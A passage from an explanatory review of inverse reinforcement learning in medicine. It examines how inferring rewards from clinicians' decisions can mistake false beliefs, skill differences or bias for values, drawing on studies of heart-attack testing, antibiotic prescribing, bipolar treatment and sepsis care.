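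If the analyst has the wrong value of β, the noise scale in the choice rule, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. But if the analyst is even slightly wrong about what treatments lead to, or about the discount factor, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5. This is a problem for the discount factor because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate also show that small changes in the observed policy, such as those from estimating it on a limited sample, can in principle lead to an almost completely wrong reward.

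Another invented example shows how a small error about treatment effects can do this. Suppose a treatment leads to either recovery or relapse, and the analyst thinks each is 50% likely. A reward of 1,000 for recovery and −1,000 for relapse then has an expected value of zero, and so does a reward of zero for both. Under the analyst's assumption, no behaviour can distinguish the two rewards. But if the true probability of recovery is 51%, the treatment has an expected value of 20 under the first reward and still zero under the second.

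These worst-case results show that guarantees fail when the reward could be anything, but they don't show that inferred rewards are usually this wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest that analysts might avoid the worst cases by restricting the rewards they consider, as long as the true reward is among them. Clinical studies already restrict rewards. The ventilator study, for example, allowed only seven weights between 0 and 1, which rules out rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 that cancel.

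In the drug example, the reward has a single unknown, and the analyst's error is proportional to the clinician's. When the clinician overestimates the gain fivefold, the analyst overestimates the clinician's concern for survival fivefold. If the true gain were 9.9 points instead of 10, the analyst would infer a value of 10.1, which would do little harm. Modest restrictions can therefore make the inference usable where clinicians' beliefs are nearly right, but they can't correct a belief that is badly wrong.

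Skalse and Abate also recommend combining IRL with other sources of data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites attempts to improve the model of how people choose, either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. The most direct way to check for a false belief about risk is to find out what happened to the patients.

### Testing for heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) made that check for emergency doctors deciding whether to test patients for a blocked coronary artery, a cause of heart attacks. Doctors can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart. If doctors find a blockage, they can open the artery with a stent or bypass it with surgery.

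Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the records of a large urban teaching hospital from January 2010 to May 2015. They excluded patients aged 80 or over and those who were already very ill or had a known recent blockage, leaving 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or surgery. The researchers take the 14.6% as the yield of testing, reasoning that a cardiologist who finds a blockage will treat it.

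They then trained a model on three quarters of the patients to predict the yield, using 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. They evaluated it mainly on the remaining patients. The researchers used the model to find groups of patients whom doctors might be testing too much or too little, then looked at what happened to those patients to judge whether the doctors or the model had been right.

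Among tested patients, the yield ranged from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained, compared with about $46,000 for the highest-risk fifth. At a common threshold of $150,000 per year of life gained, the hospital could have dropped 62.4% of its tests.

Over-testing alone is not evidence of a false belief. A doctor who would go to almost any expense to avoid missing a heart attack might knowingly test low-risk patients, and payment incentives could have the same effect. But neither motive would lead the doctor to leave high-risk patients untested, so finding that doctors also tested too little would be stronger evidence of a false belief.

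### What the doctors knew and the model did not

Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk. They may have missed the danger, or they may have seen that these patients were safer than their charts suggested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found strong evidence that doctors did have such knowledge. The patients in the evaluation sample had 266 positive tests. If the model's predictions were right for the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have produced another 2,738 positive tests, which is implausible.

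Some of the missing knowledge came from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that doctors see during the visit but the main model did not include. When the researchers added the tracings for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all the highest-risk patients who had gone untested. An analyst who relied on the original model would have mistaken much of the doctors' sound judgement for error.

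The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, counting deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages that doctors diagnosed late and blood tests confirmed. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines call for considering a test. But the patients with the highest predicted risk were in fact at high risk, regardless of what their doctors had seen. The rate was 15.6% in the top group, which made up 0.15% of untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which made up another 0.75%.

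Doctors might still have recognised the danger and decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this by looking at who had been given an ECG or a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors who suspect a blockage order an ECG even for patients they can't operate on, because the result guides drugs and monitoring, and they order the troponin test too. Among high-risk patients who had no test for blockage, 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test had a serious event within 30 days. Both rates are below the 7.5% for all high-risk untested patients, so doctors took some account of who could benefit. Both are also well above 2%, which suggests that doctors had not suspected a heart problem in many patients who had one.

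### An experiment by shift

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used a natural experiment. Triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, influence whether doctors order a test, for example by mentioning that a patient with chest pain is sweating. Some triage shifts therefore led to more testing than others, and patients had little control over which shift they arrived on. Patients on different shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease, and differed only slightly in predicted risk.

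Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest. If doctors had left these patients untested because they knew testing would not help, extra testing should not have saved lives.

The comparison is valid only if triage teams affect long-term health solely through testing, but teams that prompt more tests might also be more alert in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer answer that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, and those patients did not benefit. That is reassuring but not decisive, because an alert team might help the sickest patients most. The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. In a related comparison, the highest-testing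 quarter of shifts tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients, while the lowest-testing quarter tested 5.8%. With that difference in testing, a 2.6-point fall in deaths would mean roughly one death avoided for every ten extra tests, which is a large effect for a diagnostic test. The experiment also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

Evidence beyond the experiment also supports the case for error. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a similar pattern of over- and under-testing in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States, although those insurance records lacked the ECG and troponin results they had used to rule out other explanations.

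### What a reward would learn from these decisions

The doctors' errors were systematic. A statistical model with 49 variables best predicted their decisions, but best predicting the tests' yield took 224. The extra risk information in the larger model helped to predict who had a blockage but had no detectable relation to whom doctors tested. Doctors seem to have used a few good predictors fairly well and neglected many weaker ones that matter in combination.

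Doctors also gave some signs too much weight. At the same predicted risk, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Chest pain does indicate a higher risk, but they responded to it more strongly than the yield of testing justified. They gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not infer a reward from these decisions. If an analyst did so and assumed that doctors knew each patient's risk, the only way to explain the pattern would be that doctors place a special value on testing people with chest pain and care less about finding a heart attack in someone with different symptoms. A system that maximised this reward would miss the same patients more consistently than the doctors do.

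Adding a larger penalty for each test to the reward could reduce over-testing, but the shift data suggest that it could also reduce testing of high-risk patients. Doctors on the lowest-testing shifts tested the lowest-risk patients 87% less than doctors on the highest-testing shifts did, but they also tested the highest-risk patients 82% less, so making doctors more reluctant to test does not improve their judgement of who needs testing.

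Doctors with more years of practice tested less overall and matched their tests to risk more closely. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that part of the pattern is error that doctors unlearn, and that it may be better to infer a reward from experienced doctors' decisions.

### Measuring how much the record leaves out

Few studies have outcomes this informative. Benac and colleagues propose a way to gauge missing information from treatment records alone, by estimating how much would have to be missing for clinicians' decisions to look nearly optimal. Their method first infers an ordinary reward and holds it fixed. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient's stay, and searches for the smallest set of adjustments that makes the recorded treatments consistent with an optimal policy. The method penalizes an adjustment once per stay rather than once per decision,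 so a single unrecorded fact can explain many decisions while adding only one penalty.

In artificial navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden, the adjustments grew with the amount of hidden information. Their average size was about 1.2 when one hidden fact governed the route and 2.7 when two did. The researchers then applied the method to the low-blood-pressure records on which conventional IRL had matched only 63% of clinicians' choices. When the method used all the recorded measurements, the adjustments raised the match to 89%, and their average size was 5.6. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the average size rose to 13.7. It was almost the same, 13.6, when they restored only measurements that predict treatment poorly, so the method responds to relevant information and not just to the number of variables.

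With large enough adjustments, the method could reproduce any sequence of treatments, so the improved match alone is not evidence that information was missing. The size of the adjustments matters more, but it too can be interpreted in more than one way. Because Benac and colleagues assume that clinicians are close to optimal, their method counts both a shared false belief and one doctor's unusual preference as missing information. In the heart-attack study, it would have attributed the under-testing to something the doctors saw that was missing from the records. A hospital could reasonably use the size of the adjustments to decide how far to distrust its records, but not to decide whether its doctors were right.

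### Which facts may count as values

Even good outcome data can't, on their own, distinguish false beliefs from unusual values. Someone could defend the emergency doctors by claiming that they care more about patients with chest pain. This is far-fetched, but Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that no data can refute it unless the analyst first restricts what the decision maker may care about. If every recorded characteristic might affect the value of a decision, any pattern of choices is consistent with accurate beliefs under some set of values. The same is true if the unseen outcomes could be anything.

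Rambachan makes errors testable by assuming that certain characteristics matter to the decision-maker only because they help to predict the outcome, and then setting limits on the outcomes missing from the data. He applied this to New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, where the outcome is whether a defendant fails to appear in court. The records show this only for defendants whom a judge released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so some judges release defendants of a kind that others detain, and he can use those defendants' outcomes to set limits on how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear.

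Suppose that 40% of the defendants a judge releases from one group fail to appear, and that at most 30% of those she detains from another group would have failed to appear if released. If the groups differ only in ways that should affect her predictions, she can't be both predicting accurately and applying the same standard to everyone. A standard strict enough to detain the defendants in the second group would have led her to detain many of those she released from the first. Rambachan found inconsistencies of this kind for at least 20% of judges. He also estimates that letting an algorithm make the decisions where the mistakes occur could improve outcomes, but that replacing judges altogether could make outcomes worse, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detention.

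Rambachan's study concerns judges, not clinicians, but the same logic applies to medicine. An old laboratory result should presumably affect the decision to test only through what it indicates about the patient's risk. Age is harder to classify, because a doctor may reasonably think that a younger patient has more years of life to gain from treatment. Deciding which characteristics may count as values requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Rambachan's approach has the advantage of making that assumption explicit and narrow enough for doctors to debate.

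### Bias against a group of patients

A raw difference in how often doctors test two ethnic groups proves little, because the groups may differ in risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients with the same predicted risk and found that doctors tested Hispanic patients less than their risk warranted. The difference was small but statistically significant.

The comparison doesn't show why. Doctors may have underestimated these patients' risk, or cared less about missing a heart attack in them. A language barrier may have kept doctors from learning about symptoms, or some patients may have declined the test. In each case, IRL would infer a lower reward for testing Hispanic patients. Leaving ethnicity out of the data would not reliably prevent this, because the reward could still reflect the same pattern through characteristics correlated with ethnicity, such as language or neighbourhood.

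If the cause is a false belief, the inferred reward contains a mistake and the first premise of the argument for steering fails. If doctors cared less about these patients, the inferred reward would accurately describe what the doctors valued, but a system that maximised it would still discriminate. Rambachan's test makes the same distinction. It allows race to affect what judges value and compares defendants of the same race, so a judge whose only fault was prejudice would pass. A test for mistaken predictions therefore can't establish whether the values behind a decision are acceptable.

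### Skill and preference

Clinicians also differ from one another, but not always because they value different things. If radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays differed only in how much they feared missing a case, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer cases. But in *Selection with Skills*, a talk on research with Gentzkow and Yu, Chan reports that radiologists who diagnose more also have higher rates of missed cases among the patients they clear.

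In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) find that variation in skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions to diagnose pneumonia. They also estimate that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. A radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately will therefore diagnose pneumonia on weaker signs, yet still miss cases that a better reader would catch.

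Suppose two radiologists, one more skilled than the other, both consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Both should then diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 10%. The more skilled radiologist can usually tell whether the probability is nearer 2% or 90%, and so diagnoses few patients with pneumonia. The less skilled one often estimates about 15%, and so diagnoses many. An analyst who assumed they were equally skilled would wrongly infer that the less skilled radiologist was more worried about missing pneumonia.

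In Chan and colleagues' model, even less skilled radiologists act rationally, because they know how uncertain they are and allow for it, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer's emergency doctors are unaware of their errors. The right remedy also differs. For the radiologists, Chan and colleagues find that policies to improve skill do better than a uniform guideline on when to diagnose.

*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) separated skill from preference in antibiotic prescribing. Danish general practitioners must decide whether to give antibiotics for a suspected urinary tract infection several days before the laboratory reports whether bacteria are present. The researchers therefore knew the test results for both treated and untreated patients, which is rare in medical records. They estimated how accurately each clinic diagnosed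 infection and how much weight it gave to antibiotic resistance, the tendency of bacteria to become harder to kill as antibiotic use increases. On average, clinics weighed the harm one prescription does through resistance at 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient. More than a third of clinics did not use the information about infection risk in patients' backgrounds and histories.

The laboratory results make the estimates of diagnostic skill fairly convincing. The figure of 0.56 is harder to interpret, because it combines how much harm doctors think a prescription does with how much they care about that harm. As in the drug example, a doctor who underestimates the harm would look like one who cares less about it.

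Ribers and Ullrich also simulated giving each clinic a computer's prediction of infection while leaving the clinic's priorities unchanged. Prescriptions fell by 25.4%, and the number of bacterial infections treated fell by 13.2%. They then left diagnosis unchanged and increased the weight on resistance until prescriptions fell by the same amount, and the number of infections treated fell by 20%. A health service that mistook poor diagnosis for a lack of concern about resistance, and adjusted the reward to compensate, would leave more infected patients untreated for the same reduction in antibiotics.

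## Methods that allow for clinician error, and what each assumes

Several research groups have built methods that infer a reward from clinicians who sometimes make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a clinician's errors from her values, so each method needs a standard of good care from another source. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (Luckett, Laber and colleagues, 2021) assumes that clinicians mostly choose the treatment that is best for the patient. Other researchers compare each clinician with the majority, or look at how patients fared afterwards. The standard largely determines which errors a method can catch.

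### Assuming that clinicians usually choose well

Luckett and colleagues consider a single choice between two treatments that affect two outcomes, Y and Z, where higher is better for both. The reward, which they call a utility, is

utility = wY + (1 − w)Z

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a treatment raises Y by 0.4 and lowers Z by 0.2. With w = 0.5, the gain outweighs the loss (0.2 against 0.1) and the patient should have the treatment. With w = 0.25, the loss outweighs the gain (0.15 against 0.1). What clinicians do for patients like this one is therefore evidence about w.

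The method doesn't require clinicians to be right every time. If they were, as Luckett and colleagues point out, nobody would need to compute a better policy. Instead, the chance that a clinician picks the better treatment for a patient with characteristics x is

P(better treatment | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·x))

where the coefficients b set how far each characteristic, such as age, raises or lowers the chance. Unlike the noisy-choice rule, this formula lets a large mistake be as likely as a small one, and it lets clinicians do worse with some kinds of patients than with others.

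The estimation has four steps:

1. Estimate from the records how each treatment affects Y and Z for each kind of patient.
2. Pick a value of w and work out which treatment is better for every patient under it.
3. Compare those treatments with the ones clinicians gave, and fit b to the pattern of agreement.
4. Repeat for a grid of values of w between 0 and 1, and keep the value that makes the recorded decisions most probable.

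Luckett and colleagues call the quantity they maximise a pseudo-likelihood because it uses the effects estimated in step 1 in place of the true ones.

In step 4, different values of w can fit the recorded decisions equally well. Suppose there are 100 patients and, for simplicity, clinicians have the same chance of choosing the better treatment for each. Under one value of w, clinicians gave the better treatment to 70 patients, and under another they gave it to 30. The best-fitting chance is 70% for the first value and 30% for the second, so the probability of the recorded decisions is 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰ under both. The records therefore can't distinguish clinicians who usually succeed at one goal from clinicians who usually fail at another. The clinicians who usually fail are a milder version of the perverse clinician in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

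Luckett and colleagues deal with this by assumption. They prove that the records determine both w and b if every patient has a better than even chance of receiving the better treatment. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they give a more technical alternative. If errors follow the model, a rival weight ties exactly with the true one only when it recommends the opposite treatment for every patient, which is unusual. In one set of simulations, the method recovered the true weight of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across samples of 100 patients, even though clinicians chose the better treatment only 20% of the time.

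The method does much worse when clinicians' success rate is close to 50%, because their decisions then provide little information about any goal. With 100 patients and a success rate of 80%, the estimates again averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 60%, they averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.24, which covers a large part of the possible range. With 500 patients, the standard deviation at 60% fell to 0.08.

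Luckett and colleagues also measured how well patients would do under the resulting policy. When simulated clinicians were right 60% of the time, their care scored about 0.4 and the best possible policy scored 1.90. The learned policy scored 1.70 with 100 patients and 1.88 with 500. A policy that ignored the less important outcome scored 1.76, so inferring the weight did better only with the larger samples. But an analyst would not know in advance which outcome to ignore, and a policy that ignored the more important one scored 0.38.

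In another simulation, the chance that a clinician chose well varied between patients and fell below 50% for about a sixth of them. With 500 patients, the estimated weight was still accurate. The method also performed fairly well when the researchers left relevant characteristics out of the model. In the harder of these tests, with 500 patients, the incomplete model's policy scored 1.73, compared with 1.88 for the complete model's policy and 0.67 for usual care. So the method can work despite some errors that recur in the same kind of patient.

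But the simulated errors didn't resemble the choices of a clinician with different values, and errors caused by false beliefs can. For example, the clinician described earlier thinks a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points when the true gain is 2. Luckett and colleagues' method would estimate the true gain from patients' outcomes in step 1. In step 4, a weight that makes survival count five times as much as it does for her would match all her decisions, while her real weight would match fewer. The method would therefore return the wrong weight and report that she always chooses the better treatment.

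### Antidepressants for bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues applied the method to STEP-BD, a large study of people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of both depression and mania. Antidepressants may relieve the depression but can bring on mania. The researchers used the part of the study in which clinicians treated patients as they saw fit, and counted patients as treated if they took any of ten antidepressants. One analysis weighed depression against mania, and another weighed depression against side effects such as tremors and a dry mouth. As a sensible precaution against confounding, they used a separate part of the study, which had assigned treatment at random, to find out which characteristics predict these outcomes.

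They fitted three models for each pair of outcomes. The simplest uses the same weight and the same chance of good treatment for every patient. The next lets the chance vary between patients, and the most flexible lets both vary. The table gives the average of any quantity that varies.

| Depression weighed against | What varies between patients | Weight on depression | Chance of better treatment | Improvement over usual care |
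|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Nothing | 0.039 | 0.431 | 1.8% |
| Mania | Chance | 0.039 | 0.440 | 3.9% |
| Mania | Chance and weight | 0.334 | 0.448 | 8.3% |
| Side effects | Nothing | 0.601 | 0.462 | 5.2% |
| Side effects | Chance | 0.100 | 0.472 | 5.7% |
| Side effects | Chance and weight | 0.378 | 0.487 | 6.1% |

In all six fitted models, clinicians gave the better treatment less than half the time on average, which violates the coin-toss condition. This also casts doubt on the method's premise that clinicians try to maximise a patient's utility and roughly succeed, because such clinicians should do better than chance.

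Under the simplest model, which assumes the same chance of error for everyone, the method selects the weight whose agreement with clinicians is furthest from 50% in either direction. It selected 0.039, which matched 43.1% of decisions, so no weight on the grid matched more than about 57%. The method selected this weight because clinicians departed from its recommendations slightly more consistently than they followed those of any other weight. That makes 0.039 hard to read as the importance clinicians attach to depression when they decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant.

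Clinicians may really have prescribed badly, since experts disagree about the use of these drugs in bipolar disorder. They may also have known things about their patients that the records omit, or cared about something other than the two outcomes. The estimates don't show which of these explanations is correct, and they are also unstable. The weight on depression rose from 0.039 to 0.334 when the researchers let it vary between patients. In the side-effect analysis, it fell from 0.601 to 0.100 when they let the chance of good treatment vary.

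The improvement figures are less impressive than they look, because Luckett and colleagues scored each policy with the utility they had just estimated. A policy that maximises a utility will tend to score well on it, and since each model has its own utility, 8.3% and 1.8% are not on the same scale. The separate scores for each outcome are more informative. Under the most flexible model, the estimated depression score fell from 2.480 to 2.321 and the mania score from 0.868 to 0.804 (lower is better). Luckett and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates, which assume that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If the estimates are right, patients could do better on both outcomes. But that change would be worth making however the two outcomes are weighted, so the evidence for it comes from patients' outcomes and not from the inferred reward.

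The resulting rule also depends on race and insurance. In the simplest model, the rule totals a score for each patient and recommends an antidepressant if the score is zero or more. The score starts at 0.032. Being white adds 0.129 and having insurance adds 0.007, while a history of substance abuse subtracts 0.646, mood elevation subtracts 0.007 and each year of age subtracts 0.001. For an insured 50-year-old with no history of substance abuse and no mood elevation, these rounded figures give a score of 0.118 if the patient is white and −0.011 otherwise, so the rule recommends the drug only if the patient is white.

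The analysis included race and insurance because they helped predict who received antidepressants. Adjusting for such factors is good practice when estimating what a drug does, but that doesn't mean a treatment rule should use them. Luckett and colleagues treat clinicians' decisions as a noisy stand-in for patients' preferences, so their most flexible model also uses race and insurance to estimate what each patient prefers. If clinicians prescribed differently to uninsured patients because of the cost, the model would record this as a difference in what those patients want.

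### Taking the majority as the standard

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) looked for poor decisions by comparing clinicians with their peers. They studied 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database used in the ventilator study. For each illness, they sorted patients' conditions into 200 groups and used IRL to give each group a reward between −1 and 1.

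The method runs IRL twice, first on all the records. Then, for every decision, the researchers calculate how much expected reward the clinician gave up by not choosing the best option, and average this over the patient's stay. If the shortfalls in a stay are 0, 0 and 0.3, the average is 0.1, and the stay's score is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. In the main analysis, they discarded the lowest-scoring half of the stays and ran IRL again on the rest. They reason that a stay with a few recognisably poor decisions probably contains others that are harder to recognise.

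For hypotension, this pruning hardly changed which conditions received the highest rewards. The average heart rate in the 25 best groups rose from 79 to 81 beats a minute, and average blood pressure stayed just under 69. The 25 worst groups changed more, with the average level of one marker of liver damage rising from 858 to 2,067. Discarding stays at random had much smaller effects, so the stays discarded based on their scores do differ from the others in some way.

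It is less clear that they pick out bad care. Patients whose stays the method discarded were about as likely to die in hospital as the others (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues reply, fairly, that death is only one outcome and that patients arrived in different states of health. The missing association doesn't prove that the discarded care was good, but it leaves the method without outside evidence that the care was bad. Low-scoring stays did tend to end in conditions with lower rewards, but this is only a weak check because the researchers used inferred rewards to score both the decisions and the endings.

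In the sepsis results, patients in the 25 best-scored groups were breathing 100% oxygen on average after pruning, up from 97% before. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and patients who need pure oxygen are usually very ill. Bovenzi and colleagues describe the best groups after pruning as closer to clinical norms, but their oxygen level was not. The worst-scored groups also averaged over 90%, so the cause may be how the hospital recorded oxygen or how the researchers filled in missing values. Whatever the cause, a system that steered patients towards the best-scored conditions would be aiming for a state that no clinician wants for its own sake.

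Bovenzi and colleagues also compared demographic groups. The method discarded similar proportions of stays from most groups, but a larger proportion from Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis. The paper is inconsistent about which condition showed a racial difference in rewards. According to the introduction, pruning raised rewards more for Black than for White patients with sepsis, and evenly for patients with hypotension. The results and discussion instead report the racial difference in the hypotension data and no significant differences in sepsis. The detailed statistics support the second version. Among hypotension patients, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.0098 (p = 0.026) on the scale from −1 to 1, and single patients also differed from married, divorced and widowed ones.

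From this, the researchers infer that Black patients with hypotension would benefit more than White patients from the treatment most clinicians favour, and that they may be receiving worse care. Other research on racial disparities makes that plausible. The figures directly show that Black patients' treatment departed further from the consensus, as measured by the consensus reward. About 86% of the hypotension patients were White, so the consensus mostly reflects how clinicians treat White patients. The analysis of deaths does not show whether moving closer to it would improve Black patients' health.

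Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear consensus, although clinicians differ in training, experience and resources. They also acknowledge that the first round learns from the same decisions it will later judge, so an inaccurate first reward could lead the method to discard good care. They suggest starting the first round from several random points and discarding only the stays that score badly every time, or using more rounds and discarding fewer stays in each. These changes would make the results depend less on chance, but they would not help if most clinicians made the same mistake.

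### How a shared error survives

Suppose 100 similar patients would all do better with a certain drug, but most clinicians wrongly believe it is dangerous for such patients and withhold it from 85 of them. The other 15 receive it from clinicians who know it is not dangerous.

The first round of IRL gives withholding the drug a higher reward, because that is what clinicians usually do. Under this reward, the 15 correct decisions have the largest shortfalls, so pruning removes them first. The second round then learns from the other 85 patients, none of whom received the drug. Before pruning, the noisy-choice rule put the advantage of withholding (multiplied by the noise scale β) at the logarithm of 85/15, or about 1.7. After pruning, the estimate has no upper limit. All the remaining decisions are wrong, and the removed patients were the only ones whose results could have exposed the error.

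Suppose instead that the drug is dangerous for these patients and clinicians carelessly gave it to the 15. The treatment records would be identical, and pruning would work as intended. Pruning removes errors that few clinicians make, but it entrenches errors that most of them make.

The coin-toss condition can fail in the same way. Suppose the drug improves survival but causes nausea. A weight on survival high enough to justify the drug matches 15% of the clinicians' decisions, while a lower weight matches 85%. If these were the only patients, the two weights would fit equally well, as in the example with 70 and 30, and assuming that clinicians beat a coin toss would lead us to choose the lower weight, which is wrong. Decisions about other patients could correct this error if clinicians judge the drug accurately for them.

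### Judging decisions by what happened next

Patients' outcomes could reveal the error, since the 15 who received the drug should do better than the 85 who didn't. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) use outcomes to separate good decisions from bad ones before inferring a reward. They studied 12,305 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV and 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Singapore. For the sepsis patients, clinicians set doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours.

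Their method evaluates each step separately, so it doesn't assume that everything done for a survivor was right or that everything done for a patient who died was wrong. In the more refined of two versions for sepsis, a step gets one point if the patient's organ-failure score rises, one if lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) rises to more than 2, and one if average blood pressure falls to below 65. The method flags the decision at that step as poor if the step has more points than the average for patients in a similar condition. For diabetes, it flags a decision if two measures of blood sugar both rise by the next visit.

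From the flagged and unflagged decisions, Perera and colleagues build three policies:

- The bad policy copies the flagged decisions.
- The good policy imitates the unflagged decisions and learns to stay away from the flagged ones.
- The middling policy copies a random mixture of the other two, half from each in the case of sepsis.

They apply all three policies to the recorded conditions of a separate group of patients. They then train a reward function to give the good policy's treatments the highest total reward and the bad policy's the lowest. Finally, they compute a treatment policy that maximises this reward.

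The reward starts from clinicians' decisions, but the researchers set the standard behind it, with clinical experts helping them choose the measurements and thresholds. Perera and colleagues argue that it is easier to recognise clearly bad steps than to define ideal care, which seems right. The resulting reward, however, reflects which treatments tended to precede a worsening in three measurements more than it reflects what clinicians were trying to achieve.

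The flagging can penalise an action even when no demonstrably better treatment exists, contrary to the paper's claim. The formula compares the patient's next measurements with the average for similar patients, whatever treatment those patients received. If that average is 0.6 points, one worsening measurement is enough to flag a decision, even when the clinician gave the best treatment available and the patient was unlucky. A treatment that takes longer than four hours to work may also look like a mistake.

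For sepsis, the estimated death rate was 11.87% under the learned policy, 14.76% under the best rival method and 21.36% under the clinicians. For diabetes, the estimated share of patients whose blood sugar remained high was 58.2% under the learned policy, 66.4% under the best rival and 73.6% under the clinicians. Nobody was treated under the learned policies. To estimate deaths, the researchers grouped recorded stays by expected total reward and looked up the death rate in each group.

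There are good reasons to doubt that the policy would nearly halve deaths from sepsis. Any evaluation from old records depends on cases in which clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. By the researchers' own measure, clinicians did so in 860 of 37,915 treatment steps, or about 2%. The researchers give a margin of ±0.01 percentage points for the death rate, but their test group had only about 3,000 patients. In a group that size, chance alone would typically move a rate near 12% by more than half a percentage point, so the margin can't include sampling error. Perera and colleagues report that data were especially scarce for the sickest patients and call for prospective trials.

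In the method's favour, the learned reward was higher for patients who survived, although the researchers had not trained it on survival. This is only modest evidence that the three measurements track something important, because patients with failing organs and high lactate are more likely to die in any case. The policy also recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. Perera and colleagues cite trials that support this, but vasopressors raise blood pressure directly, and falling blood pressure is one of the method's three signs of a bad decision. The policy might therefore be improving the measurement without helping the patient.

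### Ranking whole hospital stays

Another way to use outcomes is to keep all the records but learn more from the better ones. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026) introduced HALIDE, which does this for students using a tutoring program. Apprenticeship learning means learning a policy from someone else's decisions, usually by inferring a reward. The paper argues that students' imperfect decisions are informative as long as the method ranks them by quality. Islam's doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), extends HALIDE to hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis.

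HALIDE gives each decision a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−αz))

where z is a measure of the quality of the whole stay and α controls how sharply the weights differ. With α = 1, a stay with z = 1 has a weight of 0.73, and a stay with z = −1 has a weight of 0.27, so decisions from the better stay count 2.7 times as much. Islam distinguishes this ranking from a reward. A reward specifies what to optimise, whereas the ranking specifies which decisions to trust. The distinction is real, but somebody still has to decide what makes a stay good, and that choice influences the reward that the method infers.

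Islam tested HALIDE on records from the Christiana Care health system, the Mayo Clinic and MIMIC. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how well each method predicts the treatments clinicians gave. The unweighted figures come from an earlier method that HALIDE builds on.

| Records used for training | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert stays only, unweighted | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.848 |
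| Expert stays only, weighted | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.846 |
| All stays, unweighted | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.852 |
| All stays, weighted (HALIDE) | 0.627 | 0.678 | 0.869 |

Islam concludes that ranking helps, particularly with large and varied datasets. On MIMIC, HALIDE scored 0.017 better than the unweighted method, which is consistent with that conclusion, but scores varied by about 0.1 between test runs. At Christiana Care, adding the weaker stays made predictions worse even with the weights.

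A more basic problem is that these scores reward agreement with the recorded treatment. A method that allows for error would therefore lose points whenever it identified a clinician's mistake and avoided it.

Islam warns that the ranking may reflect differences in which patients clinicians see. In an invented example, a drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Clinicians give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. Of the 100 patients who receive the drug, about 34 die (32 severe and between 1 and 2 mild). Of the 100 who don't, 18 die (10 severe and 8 mild). The drug lowers the risk in both groups, yet stays without it have better outcomes because fewer of those patients were severely ill. If the records show how severe each case was, analysts can compare patients of similar severity. If clinicians judged severity from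 something they never wrote down, a ranking by outcome will teach the system to withhold a drug that works.

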